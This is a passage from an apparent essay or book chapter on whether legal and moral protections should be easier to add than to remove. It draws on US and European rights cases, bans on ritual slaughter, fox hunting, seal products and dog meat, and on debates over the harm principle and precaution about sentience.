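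Suppose two parties want shares of the same thing. Let *T* be the total amount, and let federal law guarantee the first party at least *f*. A state can then give the second party at most *T* − *f*, so raising the first party's guaranteed minimum lowers the second party's maximum by the same amount.

A dispute about California farms comes close to this. From 1975 the state let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, on up to 120 days a year. On those days growers could keep organisers out for at least 21 hours. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this access took the growers' property, so the state would have to pay for it. The ruling raised the growers' guaranteed minimum from 21 hours to 24, so California could no longer give organisers any access without paying. The Court distinguished the PruneYard case because a shopping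 centre is already open to the public.

Most rights can't be divided by the hour, but they can conflict in the same way. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court held that a state anti-discrimination law entitled James Dale to return to the Boy Scouts, who had expelled him as an assistant scoutmaster after learning he was gay. The next year the US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that forcing the Scouts to take him back would violate their First Amendment freedom of association. New Jersey had tried to give gay people more protection than the federal minimum, but the Scouts' federal right took precedence.

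The slogan still has some use despite these cases. It works best for rights against the state, for the same reason that the ratchet worked in *Morgan*. A state can pay for more defence lawyers, or require its police to get warrants in more situations, without infringing any private person's federal right. The slogan is much less reliable for rights that private people hold against one another.

### The highest standard in Europe

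European lawyers have debated a more ambitious rule. Members of the European Union protect rights to different degrees, and one proposal was that the EU's Court of Justice should adopt, for each right, the highest level of protection that any member provides. EU membership would then not reduce anyone's rights.

Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law, argued that this "maximum standard" breaks down when one right limits another. *SPUC v. Grogan* (1991) is an example. Since 1983 Ireland's constitution had protected the right to life of the unborn, with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother. An Irish anti-abortion society sued student leaders, including Stephen Grogan, for distributing the names and addresses of clinics in Britain where abortion was legal. The Court of Justice could not have adopted the highest protection of both unborn life and a woman's control over her body.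 Choosing the first might have made Irish law the standard for the whole Union, while choosing the second would have meant adopting another country's standard and rejecting the Irish rule.

The Court avoided the problem. It agreed that abortion was a service under European law, but ruled that Ireland's ban on the students' leaflets didn't restrict trade in services, because the students weren't working for the clinics. The Court therefore had no authority to decide whether the ban violated the students' rights.

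A defender of the maximum standard could limit it to rights that don't conflict with others, but there may be few of these. Even with property, applying the highest protection found in any member state might prevent another state from controlling rents or requiring landowners to let walkers through. People who seem to want the most protection for every right are probably thinking of a particular right-holder.

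In 2018 about two thirds of Irish voters chose to remove the 1983 provision. A rule that constitutional rights may be extended but never cut would have forbidden this, though many of those voters believed they were extending women's rights.

### After *Dobbs*

Brennan's footnote limited what Congress could do to rights the Court had recognised, but it did not stop the Court from cutting them itself. When the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs*, the three dissenters protested that young women would have fewer rights than their mothers and grandmothers had.

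The majority answered that the Court had withdrawn rights before, and relied partly on *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid in Washington State, had sued for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women. The Court had previously struck down such laws because they violated the freedom of employers and workers to agree on any wage. It reversed that position in Parrish's case, so employers lost a constitutional right and she received the back pay. If the Court could never withdraw a right, minimum wage laws might still be unconstitutional.

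The dissenters thought the Court had been right to abandon the old freedom of contract, because the Great Depression had shown that an unregulated market could leave workers without enough to live on. They thought nothing comparable had changed since *Roe*. So even they accepted that the Court could sometimes cut a right, but they wanted it to have a much better reason for doing so.

*Dobbs* also removed Sager's main objection to the Human Life Bill. There is no longer a federal right to abortion, so declaring the unborn to be persons wouldn't free the states from any limit the Court has imposed. Members of Congress have introduced such a declaration several times as the Life at Conception Act, including in January 2025, but it hasn't passed. If it did, *Boerne* would be a serious obstacle, because Congress would be deciding what a term in the Fourteenth Amendment means. The justices could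 still adopt the same definition themselves.

*State Constitutional Rights and Democratic Proportionality* observes that state constitutions have become more important as federal courts retreat on abortion. Voters added abortion rights to Michigan's constitution in 2022 and to Ohio's in 2023. Federal rights are usually described as a floor, meaning that states can add protections beyond them, as these voters did. But if the fetus had a federal right to life, that right might limit the abortion rights that states could give women.

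That depends on a point Galebach stressed in 1981, that the amendment restricts states and not private clinics. Some advocates of personhood answer that a state denies the unborn equal protection if it punishes the killing of people after birth but permits it before birth. If they are right, every state would have to restrict abortion. Otherwise, personhood would stop states from funding abortions or performing them in public hospitals but would add little to their power to ban private ones, because *Dobbs* already gave them that power.

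## Animal protection and traditional practices

Laws that protect animals mostly require people to stop doing something, and seldom require anyone to give up the use of her own body. But some of those people regard the practice as a religious duty, and others have made a living from it for decades. The table compares four such laws, with the year each took or takes effect.

| Prohibition | Who loses what | How the law acknowledges it |
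|---|---|---|
| Slaughter without stunning (Flanders and Wallonia, 2019) | Some Jews and Muslims lose a religious rite | Delay, a reversible kind of stunning, imports |
| Hunting wild mammals with dogs (England and Wales, 2005) | Hunts lose their sport and some workers their jobs | A few narrow exemptions |
| Selling seal products (European Union, 2010) | Sealers lose a market | An exemption for Inuit and other indigenous hunters |
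| The dog meat trade (South Korea, 2027) | Farmers, butchers and restaurant owners lose a livelihood | Three years' delay and compensation |

### Slaughter without stunning

Jewish and Muslim rules of slaughter require an animal to be healthy when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and to die from loss of blood. Many religious authorities therefore forbid stunning it first. Belgium's animal welfare law of 1986 made stunning compulsory but exempted religious slaughter. In 2017 the Flemish parliament removed the exemption by 88 votes to none, with one abstention, and the Walloon parliament did the same in 2018.

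Both decrees still treat religious slaughter differently from other slaughter. The slaughterer must use a reversible stunning method, such as an electric shock from which the animal would recover if nobody cut its throat. Reversible stunning doesn't yet work well enough on cattle, so Flanders lets slaughterers stun them immediately after the cut. The Flemish government appointed an intermediary to consult Jewish and Muslim organisations and gave slaughterhouses about eighteen months to adapt.

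A Muslim who accepts reversible stunning loses almost nothing when the law requires it. This compromise was useless to the Jewish believers who took Belgium to court, because they hold that any stunning makes the meat unfit to eat.

In December 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-336/19 Centraal Israëlitisch Consistorie van België and Others* (2020) that member states may require reversible stunning in ritual slaughter. The judges accepted that the Flemish decree requiring this limited freedom of religion, but found that it affected only one part of the rite and served animal welfare, which the EU treaties recognise as a public objective. They also cited a scientific consensus that stunning was the best way to reduce suffering at slaughter, and noted that Flanders still allowed imports of meat from unstunned animals. The Court's adviser, Advocate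 General Gerard Hogan, had recommended the opposite result.

The believers then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The case was harder for Belgium there because the European Convention on Human Rights lists the only reasons for which a state may limit religious practice, and animal welfare isn't among them. Peter Singer (2024) noted that the court had never had to weigh religious practice against animal welfare before, so the result was hard to predict.

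In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), Belgium first argued before the European Court of Human Rights that it hadn't interfered with anyone's religion, since it had changed only one detail of a ritual. The judges rejected this because a state may not tell believers which parts of their religion matter. But they held unanimously that Belgium had a good enough reason to interfere, because the Convention lets states protect "public morals", which can include concern for animals. The believers had objected that public morals are about how people treat one another, and that Belgium was letting one part of the population's feelings about animals override another part's religion. The judges answered that ideas of morality change. They also gave weight to the long consultations and to the earlier review of the decrees by two other courts.

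On this reasoning the sheep itself has no claim, because the Convention gives rights only to persons. The judges made clear that they weren't weighing two rights of equal value. They justified the decrees by the public's dislike of cruelty, which is an uncertain basis for protecting animals, since the public may stop caring. This justification also resembles Patrick Devlin's appeal to a society's shared morality. The decrees are easier to defend than a ban on gay sex because a conscious animal with a cut throat suffers whatever the public thinks, but the Convention gave the judges no direct way to rely on that suffering.

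The judges in Strasbourg, like those in Luxembourg, pointed out that believers could get meat from elsewhere. The Brussels region still allows slaughter without stunning, and the believers hadn't proved that suitable meat had become harder to find. But this reply gets weaker each time another region copies Flanders. It also weakens the case for the decree, because if believers import their meat, animals in another country die in the way Flanders wanted to prevent.

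### Fox hunting

The Hunting Act 2004 bans hunting most wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales. Four years earlier, an official inquiry under Lord Burns had found that hunting seriously compromises the welfare of the fox, and that between six and eight thousand full-time jobs depended on hunting. People may still hunt rats and rabbits, and may use one or two dogs to flush out a fox for someone to shoot, under strict conditions. The Act provided no compensation. MPs offered to delay the ban, but the House of Lords, which opposed the ban, rejected the delay, so the Act took effect after only three months.

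The Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for hunting, challenged the Act together with huntsmen, landowners and others whose work depended on the sport. They lost in 2007 in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The claimants had relied partly on the right to respect for private life, but Lord Bingham replied that fox hunting is a very public activity, carried on in daylight with a good deal of colour and noise. The Act still allowed them to gather and ride across the country, provided they didn't chase a wild mammal. It restricted what they could do with their land, horses and hounds, but the judges thought Parliament was entitled to impose that restriction.

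Two years later, the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against the hunters. In a later Belgian case, the court said it had accepted that Parliament was protecting morals by ending a sport Parliament judged cruel. The hunting ruling also left governments wide discretion over whether to compensate people who lose their jobs when an activity is banned.

Hunters' liberty had some protection, because they had the same claims against assault and trespass as everyone else, but they had no immunity from Parliament. The Belgian believers had partial immunity, because a state that limits religious practice has to justify the limits in court. European human rights law gives people no general right to do as they please.

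In 1989 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects freedom of action in general, including riding a horse in the woods, although the state could still keep riders to marked paths. If hunting is banned, a German judge can therefore say that hunters have lost a constitutional freedom for a good reason, while an English judge is more likely to say that they never had one. The difference affects who has to justify the ban, but it matters little to a huntsman who has to find another job.

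Many English hunts have since turned to trail hunting, in which hounds follow a scent laid beforehand. Opponents think this is a cover for chasing real foxes. In *You Can Help Close The Trail Hunting Loophole*, a campaigning newsletter, HERBIVORE CLUB (2026) calls the practice unbelievable and warns that hunts will find a way round any new law with exemptions. In December 2025 the government repeated its promise to ban trail hunting, and in 2026 it consulted the public. As the consultation was ending, the Poole MP Neil Duncan-Jordan gave ministers a draft amendment intended to stop fox hunting for good, according to Morning Star's *MP presents bill for full fox hunting ban*. Officials were still analysing the issue in mid-October, according to ShootingUK's *Corvid trap review to report by April 2027* (2026).

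Northern Ireland is the only part of the United Kingdom with no specific law against hunting wild mammals with dogs. *The Hunting with Dogs Bill* (Allen, 2026) describes a bill now before the Northern Ireland Assembly that would ban such hunting, trail hunting and the use of terriers underground, with sentences of up to five years. About twenty organised hunts are active there. A majority of the 12,011 people who responded to a consultation supported the main bans, but only 4,864 of the responses came from Northern Ireland.

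In one respect, a ban on trail hunting would take away more liberty than the Hunting Act 2004 did. Someone who follows an artificial scent and keeps his hounds off foxes harms no animals. The government would be forbidding him to do this because it can't easily tell him apart from people who only pretend to follow a scent. It may have no better way to enforce the 2004 Act, but it would be taking a harmless liberty from him to stop other people from breaking the law.

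### Seal products

In 2009 the EU banned most trade in seal products, from fur coats to oil capsules. Many Europeans objected to the way hunters in Atlantic Canada shot or clubbed young harp seals on the ice. The EU had no authority over that hunt, so Canadian sealers could still kill seals but lost the liberty to sell the skins in Europe. The Canadian catch fell from more than 200,000 harp seals in 2008 to about 40,000 in 2011, although poor ice and a recession also contributed to the drop.

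The law exempts products from hunts that Inuit and other indigenous communities traditionally carry out and that contribute to their subsistence, so it formally took nothing from Inuit hunters. But European shoppers who had come to find sealskin repulsive avoided it regardless of who had killed the seal, and Canadian Inuit had no approved body to certify their skins until 2015. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the organisation that represents them, called the exemption an empty box and asked the European courts to annul the ban. It finally lost in 2015, when the Court of Justice held that the right to property doesn't cover mere commercial opportunities.

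The legal position is reasonable, since sellers are not entitled to buyers. But the hunters had relied on that income for fuel and ammunition, which they also needed to hunt for food. The exemption left them free to sell but did little to protect the income that made this liberty worth having.

The exemption for indigenous hunts also made the EU's ban on seal products harder to defend. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges ruled in 2014 that the EU could restrict the trade to protect public morals but had applied the exemption unfairly. Nearly all the benefit had gone to Greenland, and exempt hunts could cause seals the same pain that Europeans objected to. In 2015 the EU amended the law to require exempt hunters to consider the seals' welfare, as far as the hunters' way of life and need for subsistence allow.

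### Dog meat

South Korea's National Assembly voted in January 2024 to end the dog meat trade. From 7 February 2027, anyone who slaughters a dog for food can go to prison for up to three years, and anyone who breeds or sells one for food for up to two, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026). Its reporters found no penalty for eating the meat.

Since 1978, when the government removed dogs from its slaughterhouse rules, the state had neither clearly licensed nor clearly forbidden the dog meat trade, so farmers had something close to a weak permission. Yet the state is paying them to stop. Farmers who closed in the first six months received 600,000 won (roughly $400) per dog, and the rate then fell in stages to 225,000 won. Farms have closed faster than the government planned. By 21 September 2026, 1,339 of the 1,537 registered farms had closed, or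 87 per cent (Ko, 2026, *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*).

The payments did very little for the dogs already on the farms. 蕃新聞, citing an investigation by a Korean newspaper, reports that closed farms had registered about 394,000 dogs. About 381,000 went for slaughter or into the trade, and people adopted 623. Owners could sell their dogs for meat and also claim the payment for closing. Officials said they couldn't seize or buy the dogs unless owners gave them up, because Korean civil law treats dogs as private property. As with the slaveholders in 1833, the money went to the owners, but most of the dogs were dead by the time it arrived. The law will mainly benefit dogs by preventing farmers from breeding any more for slaughter.

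Restaurant owners had less to claim for because they didn't own hundreds of dogs. Lee Deok-sung, who has run a stew shop in Seoul for 45 years, says business has fallen to a third of what it was (Teo, 2026, *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’*). Some owners have tried black goat stew, with limited success. Some customers will miss the dish. AsiaOne's *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026) describes the last of that summer's three traditional hot days, when people eat dog to build stamina.

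Dog meat had long been going out of favour in South Korea before the ban, and younger Koreans increasingly keep dogs as pets, as The Straits Times' *Where are they?* (2026) explains. Most Koreans are therefore losing a liberty they had already stopped using, but the ban also ends the only trade that a few of them know.

### Whether cultural exemptions wrong animals

The American philosopher Susan Moller Okin asked in the 1990s whether multiculturalism is bad for women. She worried that when a state gives special rights to a cultural group, it may give the men who run the group more power over the women in it. In 2003 the Spanish philosopher Paula Casal asked the same question about animals. If a law protects animals from cruelty but exempts some people for cultural reasons, the animals those people use lose protection that other animals have.

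An animal is in a worse position than the women Okin had in mind, who may value their community's traditions, argue for changing them or perhaps leave. A lamb can do none of this, and the slaughterer's religion does not change how much the cut to its throat hurts.

Faunalytics' *Cruel Customs And The Conditional Value Of Tradition* summarises a later paper in which Casal considers whaling, hunting for sport and the Spanish festivals that torment bulls. People defend such customs by saying that traditions are valuable in themselves, that they hold a community together, or that the culture might fade without them. Casal finds none of these reasons convincing. Galgut (2019), in *A Critique of the Cultural Defense of Animal Cruelty*, agrees, and extends the argument to practices that people hold sacred. She thinks that because rituals are symbolic, their importance to believers isn't a good enough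 reason to hurt an animal. Her argument applies less well to kosher slaughter than to a village festival, which could presumably use a wooden bull instead, because a believer who thinks God commanded a particular cut doesn't see it as a symbol that he may exchange for another.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher best known for defending the rights of cultural minorities, also rejects the idea that tradition excuses cruelty. In *Realigning Multiculturalism and Animal Rights*, he points out that slavery and forced marriage were traditions too. He and Sue Donaldson have argued that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens.

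Kymlicka and Donaldson (2020) think exemptions are also unfair to the minority. In *Derechos animales y derechos indígenas*, they describe a dispute over an Ontario park that had banned hunting for decades. The Haudenosaunee claimed a right to hunt deer there under a 1701 treaty. One local animal group protested against the hunt, while another defended it and called the protest racist. Many Canadian animal advocates avoid such disputes by saying nothing about Indigenous hunting or by accepting a legal exemption for it. But the Haudenosaunee think the hunt is right and part of a proper relationship between people and animals, not a wrong they have a licence to commit. An exemption lets everyone avoid discussing whether they are correct.

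Canada's Senate once insisted that a bill against animal cruelty include an exemption for Aboriginal peoples. *Aboriginal Peoples and the Welfare of Animal Persons* accepts that the senators meant well, but warns that the exemption, which would have been unique in the criminal code, risked misleading Canadians about how Aboriginal peoples treat animals.

Kymlicka and Donaldson would prefer the two sides to argue openly, and they expect a good deal of agreement. Many Indigenous peoples have always regarded animals as persons of a kind, whereas Canadian law still treats them as property. In Marshall's interview *Multiculturalism, Animal Rights and Inclusive Citizenship*, Kymlicka says the two movements will agree on most issues, though not on some traditional hunting and fishing.

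Their theory also offers a better reason than culture for a few exemptions. They think that people may kill an animal in self-defence or when they can't survive otherwise, and they allow that some isolated or poor communities may still be in that position. This would excuse an Inuit family that depends on seal meat, and anyone else in equal need, but not a Spanish bullfight, however old the tradition.

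### Forbidding minority practices and leaving factory farms alone

Casal takes the ban for granted and asks who should be exempt from it. Kymlicka thinks we should first ask why a legislature chose that ban. Western countries confine and kill billions of animals a year in ways he thinks almost nobody could justify, yet much of the public controversy is about the comparatively few that minorities kill. For example, newspapers report it as an outrage when an immigrant eats a dog, even though their readers eat pork.

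Kymlicka traces this partly to colonial rule. European colonisers treated kindness to animals as a test of civilisation and used other peoples' supposed cruelty to justify governing them, while still hunting foxes. Today, far-right parties in Europe campaign against ritual slaughter, and he thinks they do it to tell Muslims they don't belong. He would prefer animal advocates to focus on zoos, laboratories and ordinary farms.

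He and Donaldson also think the present emphasis reduces support for animals. *Why Race Matters (especially for Animal Rights Activists)* (Hsiung 2014) quotes with approval their observation that many on the left see animal advocacy as "performing whiteness". Feminist, anti-poverty and disability groups therefore avoid it, for fear of damaging their alliances with racial minorities.

The Belgian believers made a similar complaint in court, that both decrees let people hunt and fish without stunning the animal, although human rights law protects religion and doesn't specifically protect either pastime. The Court of Justice replied that hunting and fishing would be meaningless if people had to stun the animal first, and the Strasbourg court added that farmed and wild animals die in very different conditions. *Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter*, a commentary on the Court of Justice ruling,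 welcomes the result but finds some of the reasoning poorly thought out. The comparison with hunting seems open to that criticism, because it explains why a legislature can't make anglers stun fish but not why a legislature that wants to end avoidable suffering should let people catch fish for fun.

Legislators can answer that they have to start somewhere. Belgium's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly about imported meat, holding that Flanders could pursue animal welfare by the means it had, even if EU law stopped it from going further. Kymlicka himself accepts that reformers can't tackle everything at once, or always deal with the worst abuses first. If the only alternative was to protect neither lambs nor pigs, the inconsistent law still helps lambs, because stunning them before slaughter probably reduces their suffering.

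This reply is right about the lamb, but Kymlicka's complaint also concerns the people restricted. A legislature that protects an animal can still wrong those people if it restricted them because they were unpopular. One test is whether it goes on to restrict its own voters. Britain did when it banned a sport long associated with the landed gentry. In the 1980s, South Korean authorities hid dog restaurants from foreign visitors to the Seoul Olympics, largely out of embarrassment at Western criticism, but by 2024 Koreans were giving up eating dog meat themselves. Belgium's record is harder to judge. Some of the Muslims who went to Strasbourg said that the regional parliaments had never tried in good faith to improve animal welfare at slaughter, particularly in industrial meat production. The Belgian government denied that the parliaments had been inconsistent and listed other measures they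 had adopted for animals.

A first step to protect animals can make further steps more or less likely. The Strasbourg judgment accepted that animal welfare can belong to public morals, which might help a government that wanted to ban cages or force-feeding. But voters might also decide that their country has dealt with cruelty to animals, because they now see it as something other people did.

Concern for animals doesn't seem to reduce concern for minorities. Kymlicka describes experiments in which some people read an article about how similar humans and animals are, while others read one about human superiority. The second group then showed more prejudice against human outsiders. Reading an article is very different from living under a law, and a law aimed at a minority could easily increase prejudice. Still, the experiments count against the common assumption that people can value animals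 more only by valuing some humans less.

### What the third step gets right

Each of the four laws reduces what somebody can legally do, so on a descriptive view of liberty the third step of the argument holds every time. Someone with a moralised view can deny that a person loses any liberty when the law stops him from wrongly hurting an animal. He would then have to show that killing a dog for stew is wrong, and probably explain why he doesn't also condemn killing pigs. He would also have to count the honest trail hunter's loss of liberty if trail hunting is banned.

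People under the same law can lose very different amounts. A Korean who never liked dog meat loses only an option he wouldn't have used, while Lee Deok-sung may lose the work he has done for 45 years. If we rank liberties by importance, the believer who can no longer have an animal killed as he thinks God requires has probably lost more than the sealer who has to find another buyer, though the sealer may end up much poorer. The believer also had more legal protection, since he could make a government justify its law before three courts, while the sealer had no right to his customers.

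The concessions each group received don't follow either ranking. Dog farmers were paid to leave a trade that the law had barely tolerated, while the Belgian Jews, whose freedom every court in their case recognised, were offered a method of stunning they can't use. Legislators seem to have offered whatever would not defeat the purpose of the law. Exempting the Inuit did little to weaken the EU's law, because they kill few of the seals in trade, whereas exempting ritual slaughter would have preserved the practice Flanders wanted to end. Money would not have helped the believers much either, since they weren't seeking compensation for changing what they ate.

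## Reasons for still treating expansion and contraction differently

A rule that no being may ever lose its moral standing is consistent, but a farmer can obey it and still keep his hens in cages. Most people who want a ratchet want it to guard protections as well as moral standing. They can't claim that new protections don't take away anyone's liberty, since the carter, the huntsman and the dog farmer all lost liberties. They need some other reason to make protections easier to add than to remove.

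### Ranking protection above the liberty to harm

Perhaps being safe from harm matters more than being free to inflict it. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others" (quoted in the university notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*). This rule, which philosophers call the harm principle, limits when society may interfere but leaves open whether it should. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who did much to develop Mill's idea, begins *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* with a version he thought hardly anyone would reject. In this version, the need to prevent harm to others is always a relevant reason for a prohibition, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

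This gives protection some weight but no priority. To decide which side has priority, somebody has to compare the interests at stake, and Feinberg suggested how. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, lists the three things Feinberg wanted legislators to compare:

- how vital each interest is to whoever has it
- how far other interests, private and public, reinforce it
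- its inherent moral quality.

This test favours the smoker's children, because almost everything else they will ever want depends on healthy lungs, while their father can manage without a cigar. But it sometimes favours the person who causes the harm. A pianist who has to practise at home to earn her living has a more vital interest at stake than a neighbour who finds the sound mildly annoying. Feinberg admitted that nobody could write a manual giving the exact weight of every interest, so legislators have to rely on their own fallible judgment, which is partly what people wanted a ratchet to avoid.

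The economist Ronald Coase doubted that we can say who is harming whom before we have decided the case. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that restraining a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours also harms its owner, so we should ask which party should be allowed to harm the other, instead of the usual question of how to restrain the factory. His best-known example is an English case from 1879. A confectioner had used noisy equipment in his kitchen for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor complained that he couldn't work, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

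Suppose the noise costs the doctor £300 a year, and the confectioner could avoid it by spending £100 a year on a different workshop. If the court sides with the doctor, the confectioner spends the £100. If it sides with the confectioner, the doctor can offer him £200 to move, and both gain. Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the noise stops under either ruling, and the court decides only who pays. This makes the ruling matter less in disputes between neighbours, but not in disputes about animals, because a lamb can't offer the slaughterer anything to stop.

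Coase's description also fits Lincoln's fable, since a wolf that can't eat sheep goes hungry. Most people will still say that the wolf attacks the sheep and the sheep merely stays alive. They are right, but only because they already think the sheep has a better claim to its body than the wolf does. It is much less obvious whether the confectioner was intruding on the doctor or the doctor on the confectioner. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib finds a general form of this difficulty in the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In Raz's view, we can't use judgments about harm to work out people's rights, because we need to know their rights before we can judge who has harmed whom.

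Harcourt's objection draws on changes in political debates about alcohol and drugs. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their liquor stores and bars. Earlier campaigners might have called drinking immoral, but Mayor Richard Daley talked about home values, children and pensioners. In the 1960s, opponents of the drug laws called smoking marijuana a victimless crime. By the 1990s they emphasised the damage done by the war on drugs, and Barry McCaffrey, the head of American drug policy, replied that legalisation would do more damage. Since people can find some real harm in nearly everything, Harcourt concluded that the harm principle no longer ruled out any prohibition, and that it had never offered a way to compare one harm with another.

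Harcourt thinks that even the better evidence a defender of the principle might ask for can't settle how much a harm matters. He had once sought such evidence himself, by re-examining a study that seemed to link minor disorder with serious crime. In his view, Mill, Hart and Feinberg each relied on some further value to decide how much a harm matters. Mill's was people's development into nobler and more active beings, which led him to accept laws forbidding couples to marry unless they could support a family. He didn't regard these laws as violations of liberty. Hart relied on a horror of human suffering, and Feinberg on consistency and respect for persons.

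The harm principle is not as empty as *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) claims when it calls the principle an empty vessel into which advocates can pour whatever they like. *Harm Principles* points out that writers have proposed many principles under this name, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* considers counting every thwarted desire as a harm, in which case a persecutor suffers harm when somebody stops him. Feinberg's definition excludes this, because he counted a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also violated that person's rights. Abolition could therefore ruin a planter without harming him in Feinberg's sense.

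Feinberg's definition does put the enslaved person's safety above the planter's freedom, but it relies on a view about rights to do so, just as moralised liberty did. The ranking is secure when people agree about the rights, as they now do about slavery, but when they disagree, both sides will claim harm. Law and Religion Forum's *On Mill's Influence on Constitutional Law* (2021) argues that both sides should admit they disagree about morality, so that the losers could at least "lose honestly" and have their loss recognised as a loss.

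### Distrusting conclusions that suit the powerful

Another reason for the asymmetry is that people have drawn the boundary of moral concern where it benefited them. Slaveholders decided that the people they enslaved didn't fully count, and people who eat meat decide how much pigs count. The commenter on *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)* who compared abortion to slavery relied on this pattern. If those with power have usually erred in their own favour, a proposal to remove somebody's protection deserves extra suspicion when it would give its proponents more freedom.

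Suppose that if enslaved people didn't matter, 99 in 100 planters would say so, and that if they did matter, 95 in 100 planters would still say they didn't. Someone who began with no idea, and gave each possibility a probability of 0.5, should hardly move after hearing a planter's opinion. The probability that enslaved people matter becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

The planter's opinion is almost worthless as evidence, but that doesn't make it evidence for the opposite conclusion. We should ignore him and look at the enslaved people themselves, who plainly suffer, hope and make plans like anyone else. When the excluded being is an oyster, we can ignore the people who eat oysters too, but looking at the oyster itself gives us much less evidence.

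Many cruel prohibitions also required very little sacrifice from the people who imposed them. In 1692 a court in Salem, Massachusetts, had nineteen people hanged for witchcraft. The judges gave up nothing, since they had no wish to practise witchcraft, and they thought they were extending protection to children who were being tormented. The forum post raises the question of whether we would still execute witches if we believed in them as our ancestors did. Similarly, when Parliament made "gross indecency" between men a crime in 1885, most of its members were forbidding something they didn't want to do. Hart objected to such laws because they made people repress instincts on which their happiness depended.

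These cases show that self-interest doesn't always make people condemn too little. They don't refute the narrower claim about power, because repealing the witchcraft laws mostly freed poor women, and nobody could have suspected that the repeal served the powerful. They suggest that we should distrust a moral judgment when the person making it puts the whole burden on others. This applies equally to the planter who excludes people from moral concern and the legislator who forbids other men's love affairs. Law and Religion Forum similarly complains that the success of harm claims in court tends to depend on who has cultural influence at the time.

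Some reformers did well by this standard. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that around 300,000 Britons gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s, so they were making a sacrifice for their opinion. But sacrifice is better evidence that people are sincere than that they are right. Many people have fasted, given away their property or died for false beliefs.

It can also be hard to say who the powerful are. The commenter saw people who have or perform abortions as the dominant group, and a woman does have far more power than a fetus. But for most of history the legislators who banned abortion were men, who could never become pregnant and bore little of the burden. Opponents of abortion can accuse its defenders of excluding fetuses because it is convenient, and the defenders can reply that protecting fetuses is convenient for anyone who won't have to carry them. Both accusations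 may be fair, in which case neither helps us decide what a fetus is owed.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

At 26, Kate Bainbridge fell ill with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Hospital staff presumed she was unconscious. They put a tube into her windpipe and another to feed her, without explaining either. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she wrote that suction through her mouth had been terrifying and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

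The philosopher Jonathan Birch opens *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) with her case because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If doctors treat an unconscious patient as conscious, they may give her family false hope, though careful explanation can reduce this risk. If they treat a conscious patient as unconscious, she may suffer appallingly. Birch therefore wants doctors to give pain relief to any such patient who shows signs of pain, even if they suspect the signs are only reflexes.

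He extends this reasoning to other beings that may be sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is also good enough to help people design precautions. On his reading of the evidence, this includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, many crabs, adult insects, and human fetuses from the start of the second trimester. It excludes zygotes and people who are brain-dead. (The book also discusses brain tissue grown in laboratories and artificial intelligence.)

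Calling an animal a candidate doesn't by itself forbid anything. People who might make it suffer then have a duty to consider what precautions would be proportionate, and Birch proposes four tests for a precaution:

- *Permissibility in principle:* it doesn't violate an absolute human right or depart too far from shared values.
- *Adequacy:* it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would.
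- *Reasonable necessity:* it imposes no costs beyond those needed for adequacy.
- *Consistency:* it fits with how people treat comparable risks, or they can justify the difference.

Birch would give these questions to panels of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens. Scientists would tell them how likely each option is to work, but the citizens would decide how much risk to accept. He thinks a panel could reasonably ban octopus farming, because a farm is very unlikely to meet decent standards of welfare. He suggests licences and a code of practice for insect farms instead. The Belgian parliaments that required stunning at slaughter without changing the rules for anglers would have trouble passing the consistency test.

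In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly everyone agrees we shouldn't take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, so the practical question is which risks are excessive. They defend the Birch framework, which uses eight criteria to judge the evidence for an invertebrate's sentience, four about its nervous system and four about its behaviour.

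The possibility that one mistake would be worse than the other is a better reason for caution than the ranking of harms or the suspicion of power, because it can matter even to someone who has no idea which side is right. But precaution doesn't always favour a prohibition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, closing schools protected people from infection. Birch describes a paper in which Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that keeping schools open was the precautionary policy, because closing them exposed children to isolation, abuse and lost learning. Britain kept schools open during the lockdown of November 2020 but closed them in January 2021, when a new variant was spreading.

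Sometimes the cautious choice is to relax a prohibition. If British doctors and a patient's family decide that keeping her alive is no longer in her interests, the doctors may legally stop feeding her through a tube, and she may take two or three weeks to die. They try to sedate her, but according to the official guidance they often don't increase the dose fast enough, because a doctor who gives too much risks prosecution. The law against killing patients is meant to protect them, but here it may leave a patient in pain. Birch wants doctors to be able to give large doses without fear of punishment. An expand-only rule would forbid this change if it counted as removing a protection, though it is hard to see whom that would help.

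### A small calculation

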